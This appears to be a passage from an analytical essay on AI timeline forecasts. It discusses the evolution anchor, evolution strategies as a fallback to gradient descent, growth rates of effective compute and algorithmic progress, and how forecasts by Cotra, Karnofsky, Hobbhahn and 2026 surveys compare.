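Qiu and colleagues tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model but used the same settings for every run of their own method, evolution strategies, so the tuning did not favour it. The results cover only one kind of puzzle, though, and gradient descent had already trained all of these models on text. The results are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if gradient descent failed. Gradient-free training can also help when a reward depends on several outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), for example, uses it with a reward that depends on how a model's answer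 relates to its separate response about what it knows.

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch without gradients. The model calculated only with whole numbers, which makes ordinary gradient descent difficult because rounding removes most slopes. To save memory, the researchers built the random changes to each weight matrix from two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this can reduce about 17 million random numbers to 8,192. This method made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion parameters and large populations.

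The language model trained by evolution strategies with 1,048,576 copies reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by plain SGD. This does not show that evolution strategies are the better search method, because the two networks had different designs and number formats, and plain SGD usually does worse than Adam on transformers. Both losses are also high compared with Chinchilla's estimated loss, which is about 0.7 bits per byte if a token is four bytes long, although the texts were different.

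Sarkar and colleagues found that evolution strategies need large populations to train a network from scratch, but not to adjust one that is already trained. They also proved that when the random changes are small enough for stable training, the update approaches the ordinary gradient as the network grows. Evolution strategies are therefore a weaker fallback if gradient descent fails, since a method that follows the gradient tends to get stuck where gradient descent does.

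Random changes can restart the stalled ReLU unit if they are large enough. From w = −1, b = −1, changes with a standard deviation of 1 make the unit respond to one of the data points about 9% of the time, so the search can escape. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this practically never happens. Large changes can therefore help where gradient descent fails, but they can also make training unstable in a very large network.

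### Whether evolution sets an upper limit

In *a review of the bio anchors report* (2022), Jennifer Lin objected that matching evolution's computation would achieve nothing if researchers searched the wrong set of designs. As Ahuja and Schmidt explain the objection, repeating evolution requires a complex environment, simulated bodies that connect brains to it, and a search space that contains something like a human brain. Lin did not expect the environment to be a technical obstacle, but thought nobody knew how to specify the search space.

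Brains differ from the networks of 2020 in several ways that she considered important. Signals run backwards as well as forwards through complicated wiring, the rules for updating each cell are more complex, and the wiring changes during life. A search limited to ordinary networks might exclude these features.

Simply allowing every possible design would not help. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, with 90,902 possible one-way connections between different neurons. If each connection can be present or absent, there are about 10²⁷³⁶⁴ possible wirings. Evolution changed genes that control how a nervous system grows, rather than going through every possible wiring. Researchers would need a similarly useful way of generating designs.

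One answer to Lin is that a transformative network need not resemble a brain. A network that can write and run programs can use feedback, memory and changing procedures even if its own wiring lacks them. Since her review, models built from much the same components as in 2020 have kept gaining abilities, which makes it less likely that some unknown feature of brains is essential.

But this answer mostly supports the case in which gradient descent works. If gradient descent failed on very large networks, this might be because those networks contained no transformative setting. Evolution's computation would then be useless unless researchers also found a better search space. Lin's objection is therefore a good reason to move some of the right-hand column's 50% for evolution to "none of these".

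How far a forecast should move depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs. A commenter on Lin's review gave a probability of at most 5% that the brain has a special feature no such search would find, and put Cotra's probability at 10% and Lin's at 50%. Lin agreed that the dispute came down to different priors. If we raise the weight on "none of these" to 50% and reduce the other weights in proportion, the chance of transformative AI by 2052 falls from 50% to about 28%.

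### Converting computation into years

How long a larger compute requirement delays the forecast date depends on how fast effective compute grows. According to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, while data from Epoch AI imply a factor of 10.7. A tenfold increase in the requirement would delay the date by 1.8 years at the slower rate and just under one year at the faster rate.

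The table starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and assumes that each rate continues unchanged.

| Computation needed | Date at 3.6 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon median, 10³¹ FLOP | 2034 | 2027 |
| Medium-horizon median, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long-horizon median, 10³⁸ FLOP | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution anchor, 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2052 | 2037 |

The evolution anchor requires three million times more computation than the medium-horizon median, which adds about 12 years at the slower growth rate and six at the faster one. At the faster rate, even the evolution anchor's computation becomes available before the medium-horizon amount does at the slower rate, so an error in the growth rate can change the date more than this increase in the requirement does.

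These amounts are effective compute, so the early dates do not mean that anyone will soon run 10³¹ physical operations. At the faster rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's original median of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 2023, and no transformative model followed. This is a reason to give the lifetime anchor less weight than the 6.25% in the first table.

If gradient descent fails, 12 years is a better guess than six. The faster rate includes improvements in algorithms that researchers measured on networks trained by gradient descent, and many of these might not help a different kind of search. Without them, the growth in Epoch AI's data is 3.6 times a year, which matches Cotra and Davidson's total but covers only physical computation.

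Even the 12-year estimate depends on companies spending more every year. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow only through cheaper hardware and better algorithms, each of which Cotra assumes doubles it about every two and a half years. The same increase would then take about 27 years. Cotra's own median of 2052 is later than the table's 2040 partly because she expected spending growth to slow.

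### Why the 2020 forecast was probably too late

In his retrospective, Alexander attributes most of the error to underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of computation fairly accurately, but they expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year. According to Epoch AI's data, the improvement is 200% a year, so the computation needed for a given result falls to a third of its previous level each year.

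Over six years, a 30% annual improvement multiplies efficiency by about five, and a 200% improvement multiplies it by 729. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Much of the rest comes from training runs getting longer, which neither forecaster included. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model in 2025, the model's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from 2043 to 2030.

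Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the best classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a 2012 network, to reach the same accuracy, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to between two and three and a half years because nobody could directly optimise for a transformative task. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

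Alexander argues that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by then, and that efficiency improves faster on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Published estimates still vary widely:

| Estimate | Time to halve the computation | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 2 to 3.5 years | 22–41% |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 16 months | 68% |
| Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), language models | 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14) | 180% (80–430%) |
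| Epoch AI's figure in the retrospective | About 7.6 months | 200% |

A single rate of algorithmic progress may also be misleading. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale experiments and other published results explained less than a hundredfold gain. They attributed most of the rest that they could explain to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, whose advantage grows with computation. Someone who applies the full rate to small models, or assumes that a comparable advance will arrive on schedule, may therefore overestimate progress.

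Better optimisers explain little of the forecast's error. The largest speed-up over AdamW that Wen and colleagues found was 1.4-fold, which is about 5% of a 729-fold improvement on a logarithmic scale. Changes to architecture, data and training recipes could explain much more. Some of those changes made gradient descent work better, but the forecast date was too late mainly because the forecast underestimated how fast a working method would improve.

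### Yudkowsky's objection and the bounding reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected Cotra's whole forecasting method in a 2021 essay. He pointed out that the human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted the date of AGI by asking when computers would have 20 watts of power, because different methods of building AI use the same resource in different ways. If the first AGI came from a new method, Cotra's figures for parameters and training data would be irrelevant.

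Ahuja and Schmidt illustrate the point with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts. No amount of computation would have turned it into GPT-3. Yudkowsky expected new methods to arrive well before Cotra's median date, and he once offered the economist Bryan Caplan, not entirely seriously, an even-odds bet on 2030.

He also suspected that a GPT-style network of the size Cotra described would mostly level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the ability people then expected of GPT-4. This is close to Cotra's first worry about gradient descent. The evidence so far is against his suspicion, since models have gone well beyond GPT-4. But nobody has trained a network as large as the one Cotra described, and later models also rely on new training methods.

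In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees that nobody will build transformative AI through one enormous run of blind trial and error. He expects many narrower systems to improve and combine. He still finds the calculation useful because it describes an expensive route that should eventually become affordable. If researchers find a cheaper route first, transformative AI arrives earlier, so a new method is no reason to expect a later date.

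He used this argument to set a range of reasonable probabilities for each date:

| Date | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found easy to understand |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33–90% |

The argument holds as long as the expensive route works, but it may not work if gradient descent can't find capable settings. Karnofsky accepts that some tasks may be unlearnable even with huge amounts of trial and error. If so, affordable computation no longer sets a latest date, and Lin's objection means that evolution may not set one either. Karnofsky partly allows for this by keeping his probability for 2100 at two thirds.

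The upper end of his range for 2036 now looks too low. If Crox's recalculation is roughly right, a probability above 50% for that date is easy to defend. Alexander credits Yudkowsky with the more general argument that AGI would come early, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because people would find something better. The first possibility has turned out closer to the truth, though Yudkowsky had put more weight on the second.

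Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety organisation Apollo Research, kept Cotra's framework and changed its inputs in 2022:

| Input or result | Cotra | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| Time for computation per dollar to double | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Model's computation compared with a brain's | 10 times | One third |
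| Five hypotheses cheaper than the evolution anchor | 80% | 87% |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 3% |
| None of these | 10% | 10% |
| Median date | 2052 | 2036 |

Hobbhahn moved the median by 16 years while barely changing the probability that existing methods would work. His smaller model makes a large difference, because a model that does 30 times less computation per second also has fewer parameters and needs less data. Under Cotra's formula, training it takes about 500 times less computation. Hobbhahn also gave the evolution anchor less weight because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient, but this has little effect on the median.

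He also criticised Cotra for using fixed values for algorithmic progress and hardware prices instead of ranges. Alexander thinks ranges might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress. Both forecasters later moved their medians earlier. By 2022, Cotra's was 2040, and by the end of 2023, Hobbhahn's was 2030 or earlier.

### Forecasts in 2026

Alexander describes the forecasts of early 2026 as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates coming mostly from people who expect current methods to fail. The AI Futures Project is near the early end. According to the retrospective, its members guess that AI will seriously speed up its own development once it can do tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the project's Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that task time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months.

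At this rate, METR's 16 hours in March 2026 would grow to three working weeks in early 2027 and three working months by about the start of 2028. This is only an extrapolation, and the threshold is for faster AI research, not for AGI. Alexander also warns that a real project of a few weeks may correspond to a very different length on METR's scale.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reported much later dates. The median panel member gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions.

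Doubts about gradient descent can explain the panel's 20% chance of no AGI by 2100, but they do not easily explain the median date of 2050, which assumes that AGI arrives. Suppose a panel member expects AGI in the early 2030s if current methods work and after 2050 if researchers have to replace them. To reach a median of 2050, this person would have to give current methods only about a 50% chance of working, even assuming AGI arrives this century. That is far more doubt than Cotra had in 2020.

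Most of the gap therefore probably has other causes. FRI's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where AI falls short could delay the date until long after AI had begun to transform the economy. Panel members may also expect slower growth in computation, or more trouble collecting data for tasks that are hard to score. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, FRI says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This suggests that the disagreement is more about speed, as in Cotra's original forecast, than about whether training will keep working.
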